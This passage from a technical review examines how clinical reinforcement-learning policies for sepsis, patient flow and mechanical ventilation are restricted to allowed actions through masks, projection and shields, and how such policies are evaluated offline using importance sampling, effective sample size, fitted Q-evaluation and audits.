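Huang and Ontañón give an example with four equally likely actions, one of them forbidden. Masking raises the probability of each allowed action from 0.25 to 0.33 and lowers that of the forbidden action to practically zero. Suppose the learner takes the first allowed action and receives a reward of 1. The update then raises that action's score in proportion to 0.67, lowers the other two allowed scores in proportion to 0.33 each, and leaves the forbidden action's score unchanged. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy.

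If the rules forbid every action, all 25 scores equal the large negative number. Softmax then gives each forbidden action a probability of 4%, and the program continues without an error message. The code therefore has to check that at least one action is allowed before it applies the mask.

Another mistake is to apply the mask when drawing an action but not when computing the update. Huang and Ontañón tested this on a resource-harvesting task in a small strategy game. On the largest map, the faulty version needed 49% of the training run to solve the task, compared with 18% for the correct one. Its final reward was almost as high (38.5 compared with 40), so a programmer who checked only the final score could easily miss the error.

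When policies trained with the mask were run without it, the average reward on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17. Training with a mask does not teach a network which actions are forbidden, because the network never takes one and so never gets a bad result. The software that clinicians use therefore has to include the mask too.

Leaving the mask out of training has its own cost. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied actions that are useless in most states but essential in a few, such as going down a staircase in a game. An unmasked learner keeps lowering the action's score in states with no staircase. The same network weights produce the scores everywhere, so the score also falls in the state that has one. They show that, under certain conditions, the probability of the action when the learner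 first reaches that state is at most

e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the total downward push so far. With 25 actions and K = 3, the limit is about 0.2%, compared with 4% at the start of training. A very high vasopressor dose that the rules allow only in severe shock could suffer the same way. These experiments used games in which the learner explores, however, so they do not measure the effect in learning from hospital records.

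Zabounidis and colleagues also trained a network to predict which actions are valid, for use when the true rules are unavailable. Policies scored 43.2 with the predicted mask and 43.9 with the true one. In medicine, a predicted mask would not be a hard restriction, because a prediction error could allow a forbidden treatment.

### A mask for moving patients through a hospital

*Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization* (Zhang, Hadfi and Ito, 2026) applies a renormalised mask to a different clinical problem, the movement of patients between hospital departments. Each department has its own policy, which chooses how much to speed up discharges (0, 5, 10 or 15%) and what share of incoming patients to accept (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%). This gives 20 possible actions.

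The mask removes actions that violate triage guidelines for critical care, such as routing a very sick patient to a ward without resuscitation equipment. It also removes actions that have no precedent in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. The guidelines reflect clinical judgement about what is acceptable, but precedent only shows what the hospital did before, so the second rule could block a good new route because nobody had used it. Precedent is also weak evidence of safety, since Zhang and colleagues put the rate of premature discharge from intensive care in the historical records at 2.6%.

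They tested the system in a simulation based on about 60,000 admissions, and then repeated the test without the mask:

| | With the mask | Without the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Total patient delay, hours | 2,835 ± 972 | 3,109 ± 677 |
| Premature intensive care discharges | 0.211% | 0.190% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mask is necessary, but these results only weakly support that conclusion. The difference in delay is small compared with the variation between runs, and premature discharges were slightly less common without the mask. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the unmasked policies restricted transfers too much and pushed congestion into other departments. The discharge measure is also a poor test of the mask because it counts any discharge before the department's average length of stay as premature, even if no one broke a triage guideline.

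### Continuous doses

If the policy outputs a dose as a number instead of choosing among the 25 sepsis actions, there is no list of actions to mask. When the allowed doses form a single range from l(s) to u(s), the program can *clip* the dose to that range:

a_safe = min( max(a, l(s)), u(s) )

The limit on vasopressor changes allows doses from v − 0.75 (or zero, if that is higher) to v + 0.75, where v is the last dose. If a patient's last dose was 0.04, the program would reduce a proposed dose of 1.0 to 0.79.

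*Projection* is the general version. It replaces a forbidden dose with the nearest allowed one:

a_safe = argmin distance(a, b), over b in C(s)

```
dose = policy(s)
if dose is not in C(s): dose = the allowed dose nearest to it
recommend dose
```

The nearest allowed dose is not always the most clinically sensible one. Suppose a drug may be given either at zero or at 5 to 10 units, and the policy proposes 3. The nearest allowed dose is 5, so a small proposed dose becomes a full treatment dose. When the action includes both fluid and a vasopressor, the team also has to decide how many millilitres of fluid are equivalent to a 0.1 change in vasopressor dose when measuring distance. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a suitable distance measure may not exist, especially for discrete actions with no natural order.

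Projection also makes doses cluster at the limit. If the upper limit is 0.79, proposals of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 all become 0.79. Krasowski and colleagues note that a learner then tries doses at the boundary far more often than those inside it. They propose instead rescaling the policy's whole range to fit the allowed one. If the full range is 0 to 1 and the allowed range is 0.25 to 0.75, rescaling turns proposals of 0.8 and 0.9 into 0.65 and 0.70, while projection would turn both into 0.75. But rescaling also changes proposals that were already allowed, and their version requires the two ranges to have the same midpoint, which few clinical limits would satisfy.

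The lesson about late filters applies here too. If the program projects doses only after training, the values of earlier doses still assume that the policy can exceed the limit. To avoid this, the learning target has to use the projected dose in the next state:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a′_safe)

Here a′_safe is the dose the policy proposes in s′, after projection onto C(s′).

### What a mask guarantees

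A mask prevents the policy from recommending any action outside C(s), even for patients unlike any in the records and even when the Q-values are inaccurate. This guarantee requires correct code and correct measurements, such as the last vasopressor dose.

A mask does not guarantee a good outcome, because the policy may still choose the worst of the allowed treatments, and the mask may exclude the best treatment.

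A mask also does not make a sequence of allowed actions safe. A limit of 500 mL of fluid per four-hour step permits three litres in a day, which could be dangerous for some patients. Adding a running total to the state would fix this problem, but other unsafe sequences are harder to foresee. Suppose a team adds a second rule to the 0.75 limit on vasopressor changes, requiring the policy to stop the drug if the patient develops a dangerous heart rhythm. Raising the dose from 0.27 to 0.786 satisfies both rules. If the dangerous rhythm then appears, one rule requires a dose of zero and the other forbids a drop that large, so C(s) is empty. The mask does not reveal this conflict until the patient is already in that state.

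### Shields

A *shield* checks an action against a model of what could happen next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Once opened, the inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and it can let in up to two litres a second. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the tank could be full three seconds later if no water leaves, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

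To compute a shield, the program works backwards from the states to avoid:

```
W = all states that break no rule
repeat until W stops changing:
    remove any state where every allowed action could lead outside W
shield(s) = the actions in C(s) that cannot lead outside W
```

In the vasopressor example, the state that combines a dose of 0.786 with the dangerous rhythm has no allowed action, so the program removes it from W. The shield then blocks the increase to 0.786 for any patient who might develop that rhythm, which could be every patient. Letting doctors stop the drug at once in an emergency would be more sensible. The shield is still useful here because it reveals the conflict between the rules before a patient is affected.

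A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, in which case it works as a mask. It can also check the policy's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that this second type of shield must stay active after training, because the policy may still propose unsafe actions.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. Engineers know the largest possible inflow and outflow of a water tank, but nobody can list every way a septic patient might respond to a dose. Krasowski and colleagues say that methods with hard guarantees do not apply where no model covers all the behaviour relevant to safety. The applications they list include drones, cars, power grids and robots, but no medical treatments.

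A sepsis model shows how demanding a strict shield would be. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) analysed a benchmark with 717 states and the usual 25 actions, built from about 17,000 patient records. He used a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of an event over a whole course of treatment. Under every possible policy, a patient has at least a 53% chance of having low blood pressure (in the lowest quarter of values) at some point. A shield that required every action to avoid this with certainty would therefore leave more than half of the patients with no acceptable action from the start.

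Gross used a different test for the shield in training. The shield accepted only the actions that gave the best chance of survival in the model, and replaced any other choice with one of these at random. The trained policy achieved 87.5% survival in the model, the highest that any policy could reach. However, this shield contains no clinical rules, and whether an action counts as safe depends entirely on probabilities estimated from the records. The policy also relied heavily on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, which was the most important input in 93% of states. Gross warns that such a policy might not work for patients outside the model.

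Another approach is to predict how each action will affect the individual patient. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield of this type for simulated people with diabetes. Insulin keeps working for hours, so several doses that are each acceptable on their own can cause dangerously low blood glucose later if they are given close together. The shield pairs each of the policy's most likely insulin doses with the possible meals and forecasts glucose after each combination, using a model fitted to the patient's history. It then lowers the probability of combinations that are forecast to make glucose too low or too high.

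The tests covered eight learning algorithms, three types of diabetes and three age groups. Policies that had met their safety limits in training often broke them on new simulated patients. With the shield, some of the strongest policies kept glucose in the target range 13–14% more of the time.

Kwon and colleagues' shield is soft guidance because it subtracts a finite amount from an action's score, so every action remains possible. It does not check forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small forecast errors in that range made it recommend sugar repeatedly. Low blood glucose begins at 70 mg/dL, so the shield leaves decisions to the original policy when glucose first becomes low. Below 60 mg/dL, a fixed clinical rule gives sugar and blocks insulin without using a forecast.

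## How can a restricted policy be tested before it treats patients?

A masked policy can choose only from the allowed actions, C(s), so it will pass any test of whether it follows its own rules. A program that picked at random from C(s) would pass too. Such a test can catch errors in the code or the patient data, but passing it is no evidence that patients would do better.

Researchers use off-policy evaluation to estimate a policy's benefit before it treats anyone. The two main types are importance sampling, which reweights the recorded patients, and fitted Q-evaluation, which models the policy's long-term value.

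### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. At each step it divides the policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the clinicians' probability of taking it. Multiplying these ratios over the whole stay gives patient i's weight:

w_i = Π π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

π_b is the behaviour policy, and Π means the product over all steps t. Suppose clinicians choose a dose 40% of the time in some state and the policy would choose it 80% of the time. A patient who received that dose has a ratio of 2 for that step, and three such steps give a weight of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

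*Weighted importance sampling*, the version behind the AI Clinician's published scores, uses these weights to average the outcomes:

V_WIS = Σ w_i G_i / Σ w_i

G_i is the patient's total discounted reward. Dividing by the sum of the weights rather than by the number of patients adds some bias but usually makes the estimate more stable.

Nobody knows π_b exactly, so researchers train a model to predict what clinicians do. Volkers, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, did this for one ventilator setting, using records of 7,281 patients. His models predicted the clinicians' choice correctly about 60% of the time when given the previous setting and about 30% of the time without it. The previous setting helps this much because clinicians left it unchanged in 53% of decisions. Errors in the predicted probabilities compound over a patient's treatment.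 If the model puts the clinicians' probability 10% too low at each of 20 steps, the patient's importance weight comes out about eight times too large.

### How many patients does the estimate rest on?

Because each weight is a long product, weights vary enormously and a few patients can dominate the average. The *effective sample size* (ESS) measures this:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

If four patients have weights of 1, 1, 1 and 9, the weights add up to 12 and their squares to 84, so the effective sample size (ESS) is 12²/84, or about 1.7. The estimate is roughly as dependable as one from 1.7 equally weighted patients. If the patient with weight 9 survived (+100) and the other three died (−100), the estimated value is +50, but it would be −100 without that patient.

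Volkers found a real case almost as extreme. One policy looked good on 1,457 test patients, but two of those patients carried 71% of the total weight. The policy and the clinicians agreed on the best action in only 17% of states. He repeated the procedure 40 times with different random splits, and the estimated values had a standard deviation of 53 on a scale from −100 to 100. Nearly half of the policies looked no better than the clinicians, so reporting only the best of the 40 would have been badly misleading. Volkers criticizes the AI Clinician paper for recommending prospective trials without reporting an effective sample size.

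Long stays make the problem worse, but it can appear with very few decisions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, with two decisions per patient and six treatments to choose from. The effective sample size (ESS) was about 94, or 0.21% of the 44,894 patients.

### What a restriction does to the weights

A hard restriction gives forbidden actions a probability of zero, so a patient who received even one of them has a weight of zero and drops out of the estimate.

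If each recorded action has a 0.9 chance of being in C(s), independently of the others, the chance that a 20-step stay contains no forbidden action is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The table shows the share of patients who remain under other assumptions.

| Chance that a recorded action is allowed | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% |

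Forbidden actions probably cluster in the same patients, which would leave more patients in the estimate than if the actions were spread evenly. Clinicians broke the 0.75 limit on vasopressor changes for only 3% of the test patients in Jia and colleagues' study, so making that limit a hard rule would remove few patients.

However, the patients who drop out of the estimate may be the sickest. Suppose that, of 100 patients, the 30 sickest all received a high vasopressor dose and 15 of them died. The other 70 received lower doses and 7 died, so overall survival was 78%. If a rule forbids the high dose and the policy otherwise does what the clinicians did, the 30 sickest patients get a weight of zero, and estimated survival rises to 63 out of 70, or 90%. The records don't show how those 30 would have done on a lower dose. A low average weight is a warning sign of this problem. The average should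 be close to 1, but here it is 0.7 because none of the remaining patients are comparable to the 30 who dropped out.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out that a terrible policy, one that never treats critically ill patients, can get a high score. Clinicians rarely withhold treatment from such patients. Those who were treated and died get weights near zero because their treatment doesn't match the policy, so their deaths barely lower its score.

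A restriction can also make the estimate more reliable. Suppose an unrestricted policy always recommends a single action, which clinicians chose half the time at each step. Only about one in a million 20-step stays would match it at every step. Suppose a restricted policy instead copies the clinicians' probabilities but leaves out forbidden actions, which clinicians chose 10% of the time. About 12% of patients would have received no forbidden action, and they would all have the same weight, so the effective sample size (ESS) would be about 12% of the total. With 10,000 patients, the estimate would use about 1,200 for the restricted policy and most likely none for the unrestricted one.

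A mask doesn't guarantee this improvement, because the policy can still prefer an allowed action that clinicians rarely took. The available evidence comes from soft guidance. Volkers penalized departures from the clinicians' probabilities. Without the penalty, the ESS on the training data was about 10 patients. With a fairly strong penalty, the ESS rose to about 60% of the training patients and 40% of the test patients, which made the evaluation more trustworthy. The estimated advantage over the clinicians on the test patients was then about zero.

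He also tried training a policy to raise the ESS directly. Nearly all the training patients then counted equally, but the ESS on the test data was only about 10% of the patients. In one nine-step stay, the policy gave the first recorded action a probability of 4%, against 71% for the clinicians. The ratio of these probabilities was tiny, but later ratios of up to 2 offset it, so the final weight was an unremarkable 3.3. A policy can therefore have a high ESS and still differ greatly from the clinicians at individual steps.

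In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) keep a sepsis policy near usual practice in another way. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes several of the 25 actions, and a separate value model picks one. The team had to cap fewer extreme importance ratios than when the value model could pick any of the 25. The policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). But the team acknowledges that an action the language model proposes may still be poorly covered in the records.

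One common adjustment can undo a restriction during evaluation. A policy that always picks one action gives most patients a weight of zero, so analysts often soften it first. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) mixes in a small share, ε, of the clinicians' estimated probabilities:

π_soft(a | s) = (1 − ε) · [1 if a is the recommended action, otherwise 0] + ε · π_b(a | s)

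Applying this formula to a restricted policy would allow forbidden actions again. If ε is 0.1 and clinicians gave a forbidden dose 10% of the time, the softened policy gives it 1% of the time. The resulting score is therefore for a policy that sometimes breaks the rules. The analyst can avoid this by applying the mask to the clinicians' probabilities and rescaling them before mixing.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

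*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) estimates the Q-values of a fixed policy. It starts with a rough guess for Q, computes a target for every recorded step, fits a new Q to those targets, and repeats:

target = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the actions a′ that the policy might take in the next state. This is the Q-learning target with the maximum replaced by the policy's own choice, so for a restricted policy only actions in C(s′) contribute. The policy's estimated value is the average Q-value of the actions it would choose in the patients' first states.

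FQE works one step at a time, so a patient who received one forbidden dose in 20 steps still contributes data from the other 19. But it depends more on the fitted model. If the policy selects an allowed action that clinicians rarely took, the model has to extrapolate, and its error spreads to the value estimates for earlier states, as it does when a policy is being learned.

Evaluating a policy with the learner's own Q-values is even worse. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that these Q-values gave estimates of the policy's value between 5 and 131 times higher than FQE did.

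FQE estimates can also reflect how ill patients were rather than how well the treatment worked. Rhee's reward was based mostly on disability three months after the stroke, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. With a penalty for early deterioration added to the reward, the FQE estimate for the learned policy was 0.0101 higher than for the physicians (p = 0.0002). Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information recorded before treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the reward. The advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291).

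This subtraction may also remove some of the real treatment effect. Rhee estimates that loss at about a quarter, which is too little to explain a fall of three quarters. Rhee still presents the method as a stress test, not as proof that the treatments make no difference. The results come from one Korean registry. The original advantage was also small, since one point on the seven-level disability scale corresponded to about 0.17 in the reward.

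*Doubly robust* methods combine a fitted value model with importance weights. Riachi and colleagues note that these methods still depend on the effective sample size. Gottesman and colleagues tested four estimators on sepsis records, two of them doubly robust, and judged all four unreliable for that problem.

Comparison with simple policies can expose a bad estimate. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) recommends comparing learned policies with simple rules and with models that imitate clinicians. For a restricted policy, a policy that picks actions at random from C(s) is a particularly useful comparison. If the learned policy scores no higher than the random one, any apparent benefit comes from the clinicians' rules rather than the learning.

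### Checking every path through a model

Formal verification uses an explicit model of how patients move between states instead of a sample of past patients. Gross analysed a sepsis benchmark with COOL-MC, a model-checking tool. In this model, the worst possible policy gives 63.3% survival and the best gives 87.5%, so treatment decisions can change survival by at most 24.2 percentage points.

The tool can also show how a policy reaches its score. Gross's trained policy at some point gave 54% of patients the highest fluid level without a vasopressor, and about 10% the highest level of both. A clinician could also use the tool to compute the exact probability that the policy withholds vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure.

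The same calculation could measure how much a restriction lowers the best possible survival. Gross allowed all 25 actions in every state. A team could remove the actions outside C(s), repeat the calculation, and compare the result with 87.5%. The team could also calculate how often patients would reach a state where C(s) is empty because the rules conflict.

These probabilities are exact only for the model, which reflects care given between 2001 and 2012. If the records make a rare treatment look better than it is, the model checker will reproduce the error. Gross repeats the benchmark developers' warning that nobody should use the benchmark to guide medical practice.

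### Changing one measurement at a time

A policy can obey every dose limit and still respond to illness in the wrong direction. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested for this by altering patients' measurements and recording how the recommended treatment changed. They call these tests counterfactual audits.

One comparison used two models trained on MIMIC-III. The first imitated clinicians and received their previous doses as input. The second combined imitation with reinforcement learning and received only the patient's condition. The imitation model looked better on the standard measures. Its average squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for the other model, and its fitted Q evaluation (FQE) score was 65.3, against 63.4.

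The main audit tested how each model's treatment changed with lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises when tissues don't get enough oxygen. Guidelines recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation. Ren and Liao set each patient's lactate to 15 levels, from low to very high, and left everything else unchanged. The second model's average treatment intensity rose at every step, by about 10% in total. The imitation model's average fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate and then partly recovered. The rank correlation between lactate and treatment was +1.00 for the second model and −0.67 for the imitation model.

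Ren and Liao attribute the imitation model's behavior to end-of-life care. Some patients with very high lactate are dying, and their doctors withdraw treatment to keep them comfortable. The records don't label these decisions, so a model can learn that high lactate calls for less treatment. This explanation is plausible, but they could not confirm it without the labels.

Another audit compared the models' responses to a drop in blood pressure alone with their responses when heart rate and lactate also rose. The second model increased vasopressors more steeply when all three measurements worsened, but the imitation model responded almost identically in both cases. On patients from a newer database, MIMIC-IV, the imitation model recommended lower vasopressor doses when all three worsened than when only blood pressure fell.

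The audits have limits too. Lactate rarely changes while everything else stays the same, so some of the altered patients may be unrealistic. The lactate audit measured fluid and vasopressor together, so it can't show which of them the imitation model reduced. Its results also come from a single training run of each model. Ren and Liao regard the audits as a safety screen and say a policy that passes still needs prospective testing.

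### Would a doctor stop an unsafe recommendation?

In most proposed uses, a doctor sees the recommendation before anyone acts on it. Researchers tested this safeguard with 38 intensive care physicians in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. Each physician assessed six invented patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses. The physician then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, and could revise the prescription. The researchers had actually written the recommendations. Four of the six were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

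The physicians also said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would have either stopped or sought a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations, leaving about 6 of the 76 that nobody stopped or questioned.

In half of the unsafe cases, a researcher playing the bedside nurse then tried to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it. Eye-tracking glasses showed that physicians looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe. But they did not look significantly more at the explanation or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to work out what was wrong.

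These results suggest that doctors catch most extreme doses but not all, which supports blocking such doses in software. The physicians also knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively, which may have made them more cautious than they would be with a familiar tool. The experiment did not test whether doctors can catch subtler mistakes among the allowed actions, which would be their main task with a restricted policy because a mask would already have removed many extreme doses.

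### From records to patients

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) arranges the evidence for a policy in six stages. Higher stages depend on the lower ones but don't replace them. The last column of the table applies each stage to a restricted sepsis policy.

| Stage | Question | Example for a restricted sepsis policy |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem match clinical reality? | Clinicians review the states, the reward and the rules |
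| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Count similar patients who received each allowed action |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Compare several estimators and report the ESS |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Vary the reward, the patient groups and the dose limits |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in real care? | Run it silently, then in a controlled trial |
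| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Track doses, overrides and changes in practice |

Retrospective testing can take a policy through the first four stages. According to Zhao, it can identify promising treatment patterns and rule out policies that the records don't support. It can't show that using the policy would improve care, because doctors may ignore a recommendation, act on it late, or change their habits in response to the system.

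Before a controlled trial, a hospital can run the restricted policy silently, computing recommendations for current patients without showing them to anyone. This would show how often live data are missing, how often C(s) is empty, and how often clinicians choose an action that the rules forbid. It would not measure whether the policy benefits patients, because the recommendations don't affect treatment.

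Zhao's review, which covers the literature through 2025, reports that prospective evaluations are scarce and that most treatment research is retrospective. Randomized studies are more common in mobile health, where an app might vary the timing of exercise reminders, but they often measure short-term responses rather than long-term health.

A trial of a policy with clinician-set limits would also need to separate the effect of the limits from the effect of the learned recommendations. If it compared only the complete system with usual care, any benefit could come entirely from warnings about dangerous doses. A third group, whose doctors saw the same warnings but no learned recommendations, would show whether the reinforcement learning added any benefit.

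## What have studies of restricted ventilator policies found?

A mechanical ventilator keeps a patient alive when they can't breathe well enough on their own, but too much air or pressure can injure the lungs. Clinical guidelines therefore limit the settings, often with exact numbers that researchers can use to define the set of allowed actions. Several teams have trained restricted ventilator policies and tested them on past patient records or simulated patients. None of the studies below used its policy to treat real patients.

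### The settings and their limits

Most of the studies cover at least two of three ventilator settings. *Tidal volume* is the amount of air in each breath. *PEEP* (positive end-expiratory pressure) is the pressure that remains in the lungs after the patient breathes out. *FiO2* is the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes in, from 21% (ordinary air) to 100%.

*Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) describes how PEEP and oxygen can each cause harm when set too low or too high. With too little PEEP, parts of the lung may collapse, and with too much, the heart may pump less blood. Too little oxygen leads to organ failure and death, while too much is toxic to the lungs and other organs. Doctors have not agreed on the best values for either setting.

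*Lung-protective ventilation* aims to prevent injury from the ventilator. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual targets. Tidal volume, the volume of each breath, should be about 6 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight, or 420 mL for someone with a predicted weight of 70 kg. Predicted weight is based on height and sex because lungs don't grow when a person gains weight. Plateau pressure, the pressure in the lungs during a pause at the end of a breath in, should stay below 30 cmH2O.

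Yu and colleagues cite research in which only about 37–42% of patients received lung-protective ventilation. A restriction based on the guidelines therefore forbids much of what doctors did, and may leave few recorded patients for testing the policy. Basing the restriction on the records instead permits settings that the guidelines warn against.

### Ventilator policies without a rule

Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained two kinds of policy on the first 72 hours of ventilation in the MIMIC-III records. Both had seven levels for each of three ventilator settings, which gives 343 possible actions, and neither had a list of forbidden settings. One kind used a standard form of Q-learning with neural networks. The other, DeepVent, used *conservative Q-learning*, which lowers the estimated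 values of actions that are rare or absent in the data.

The standard policy often recommended tidal volumes above 15 mL/kg, which is more than a litre of air per breath for a 70 kg patient. It also recommended PEEP levels of up to 15 cmH2O. Doctors rarely used tidal volumes or PEEP levels this high. The evaluation counted survival as +1 and death as −1, so no policy's true value could exceed 1. The standard policy's average estimated value was above 1, which suggests extrapolation error.

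DeepVent's recommendations were much closer to usual practice. Most of its recommended tidal volumes were between 5 and 7.5 mL/kg, and most of its PEEP recommendations were between 0 and 5 cmH2O. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimated its value at 0.743, compared with 0.502 for the physicians.

Kondrup and colleagues call DeepVent's recommendations safe because they mostly fall in ranges that clinical studies support. However, they judged this from the distribution of settings across all patients, and a policy could match that distribution and still give individual patients the wrong settings. Some recommendations may also fall outside the supported ranges, which a hard restriction would prevent.

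### Enforcing a guideline

den Hengst, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*, added such a restriction. They translated ventilation guidelines by hand into two kinds of rule. *Action constraints* say which settings the policy may choose. A cap on tidal volume would be one example. *State constraints* describe what doctors want to see in the patient, such as enough oxygen in the blood.

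The team used a filter to enforce the action constraints strictly. One version filtered a trained policy's choices, and the other applied the filter inside the Q-function during learning. For the state constraints, they used *reward shaping*, which adds smaller rewards along the way to guide the policy towards the desired condition. They compared the results with clinicians' recorded decisions, a policy that imitated clinicians, and an unrestricted Q-learning policy, all on MIMIC-III data.

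Both filtered versions chose safe actions more often than the unrestricted policy, whether the policies always picked the same action in a given state or sampled one at random according to set probabilities. The filters reduced the estimated return, which reflects 90-day survival, by only a limited amount. In FQE, the guideline-compliant policies still did better than the clinicians.

The improvement in safety is unsurprising, because the team measured safety as the probability that the policy chooses an action the filter allows. The small loss in estimated return is more informative, because it suggests that the unrestricted policy gained little from the settings that the guidelines forbid. Some of that gain may also have been an error in the estimates, in which case the filter would reduce the true return by even less.

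But the evidence for a survival benefit is weak. The effective sample size was low for the learned policies, and lowest for those that always picked a single action. Because the reweighted estimates depend on so few patients, the claim that the policies beat clinicians rests mainly on FQE.

Reward shaping had no positive effect. However, den Hengst and colleagues used the filter and reward shaping for different parts of the guidelines. The filter controlled the ventilator settings, while the shaping rewards concerned the patient's condition, so the result doesn't show that hard restrictions work better than soft guidance. A direct comparison would enforce one rule, such as a cap on tidal volume, first with a filter and then with a penalty.

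### Moving one step at a time

Roggeveen and colleagues restricted how quickly the policy could change ventilator settings. They used records of 1,118 admissions for severe COVID-19 from 25 Dutch intensive care units, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Every hour, the policy chose either a level of PEEP and a level of oxygen, or no mechanical ventilation.

The "king-knight" rule, named after the chess pieces, lets the policy move only one step from the current settings, like a king. For example, if a patient has a PEEP of 6–10 cmH2O and 40–60% oxygen, the policy can move PEEP down to 0–6 or up to 10–14, and oxygen one level in either direction. It can also change both at once. The policy may recommend stopping ventilation only from certain settings. If the patient isn't on a ventilator, every action is available.

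This rule does not cap either setting, so a patient whose doctors follow every recommendation could go from the lowest PEEP level to the highest in three hours. The rule can also delay a justified emergency change. If a patient on 21–40% oxygen suddenly deteriorates, the policy can't recommend 80–100% in the next hour, even if the doctor has already decided to give it. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that the doctor's choice can be better than the restricted policy's when a patient needs a large increase.

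They measure such differences with *delta-Q*, which is the Q-value of the policy's action minus the Q-value of the doctor's. Delta-Q is never negative for an unrestricted policy, which always picks the action with the highest Q-value, but it can be negative for a restricted one. For example, if the doctor makes a large jump with a Q-value of 8 and the best action within one step has a Q-value of 6, delta-Q is −2. The team proposes using sudden changes in delta-Q to alert doctors that a patient needs another look, though the alerts would be only as reliable as the model's Q-values.

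The team trained 69,120 models and tested each one with and without the king-knight rule, giving 138,240 policies. They applied the rule after training, so the Q-values were still calculated as if large jumps would be available later.

### Changing the reward used for testing

The Dutch study's appendix, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, defines the reward as a weighted sum of two parts. One part scored short-term changes in how well the lungs took up oxygen and removed carbon dioxide. The other scored the final outcome, including death, length of stay and where the patient went after discharge. Nobody knows the right weights, so the team trained models with six values: 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8.

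They then introduced *cross off-policy evaluation*, which tests a policy trained under one weighting against the other five. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that, compared with clinicians, a policy improves the short-term score by 1 but lowers the final score by 2. If the short-term weight is w and the final weight is 1, its advantage over clinicians is:

advantage = w × 1 − 2

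The policy looks 2 points better than the clinicians when blood gases are given a weight of 4, but 1 point worse when the weight is 1. Its good result depends on the judgment that blood gases matter a great deal compared with survival.

In the first round of testing, 17,182 of the 138,240 policies performed well. Of these, 44% turned out to be suboptimal under other weights in the cross-evaluation, which left 9,635 policies, or about 7% of the original set.

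Roggeveen and colleagues don't report separate results for policies with and without the king-knight rule, so their figures can't show whether the restriction made a policy more likely to pass or how much it reduced the estimated benefit. The rule prevents large jumps by design, but the study provides no evidence that patients would do better with it.

Cross-evaluation also doesn't remove other sources of error. It changes the reward but uses the same patients, so a policy that scored well because of a few unusual patients could score well under every weighting. With 138,240 candidates and about 335 admissions for testing, some policies will look good by chance. One model that did well in both rounds still gave unusually low values to a PEEP of 10–14 with 80–100% oxygen. Doctors tend to use this much oxygen for very sick patients, which may be why the model learned to avoid the combination.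 The team says this bias could disqualify the model from clinical use.

### Allowing only combinations that doctors have used

The number of possible actions grows quickly as more settings are included. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers six: the ventilator's control mode, breathing rate, tidal volume, driving pressure (the pressure added for each breath), PEEP and oxygen. Even with fairly coarse levels defined by clinicians, these make 26,880 combinations. The team kept only the 1,870 combinations (about 7%) that occurred in the records of 12,572 patients from American and European databases.

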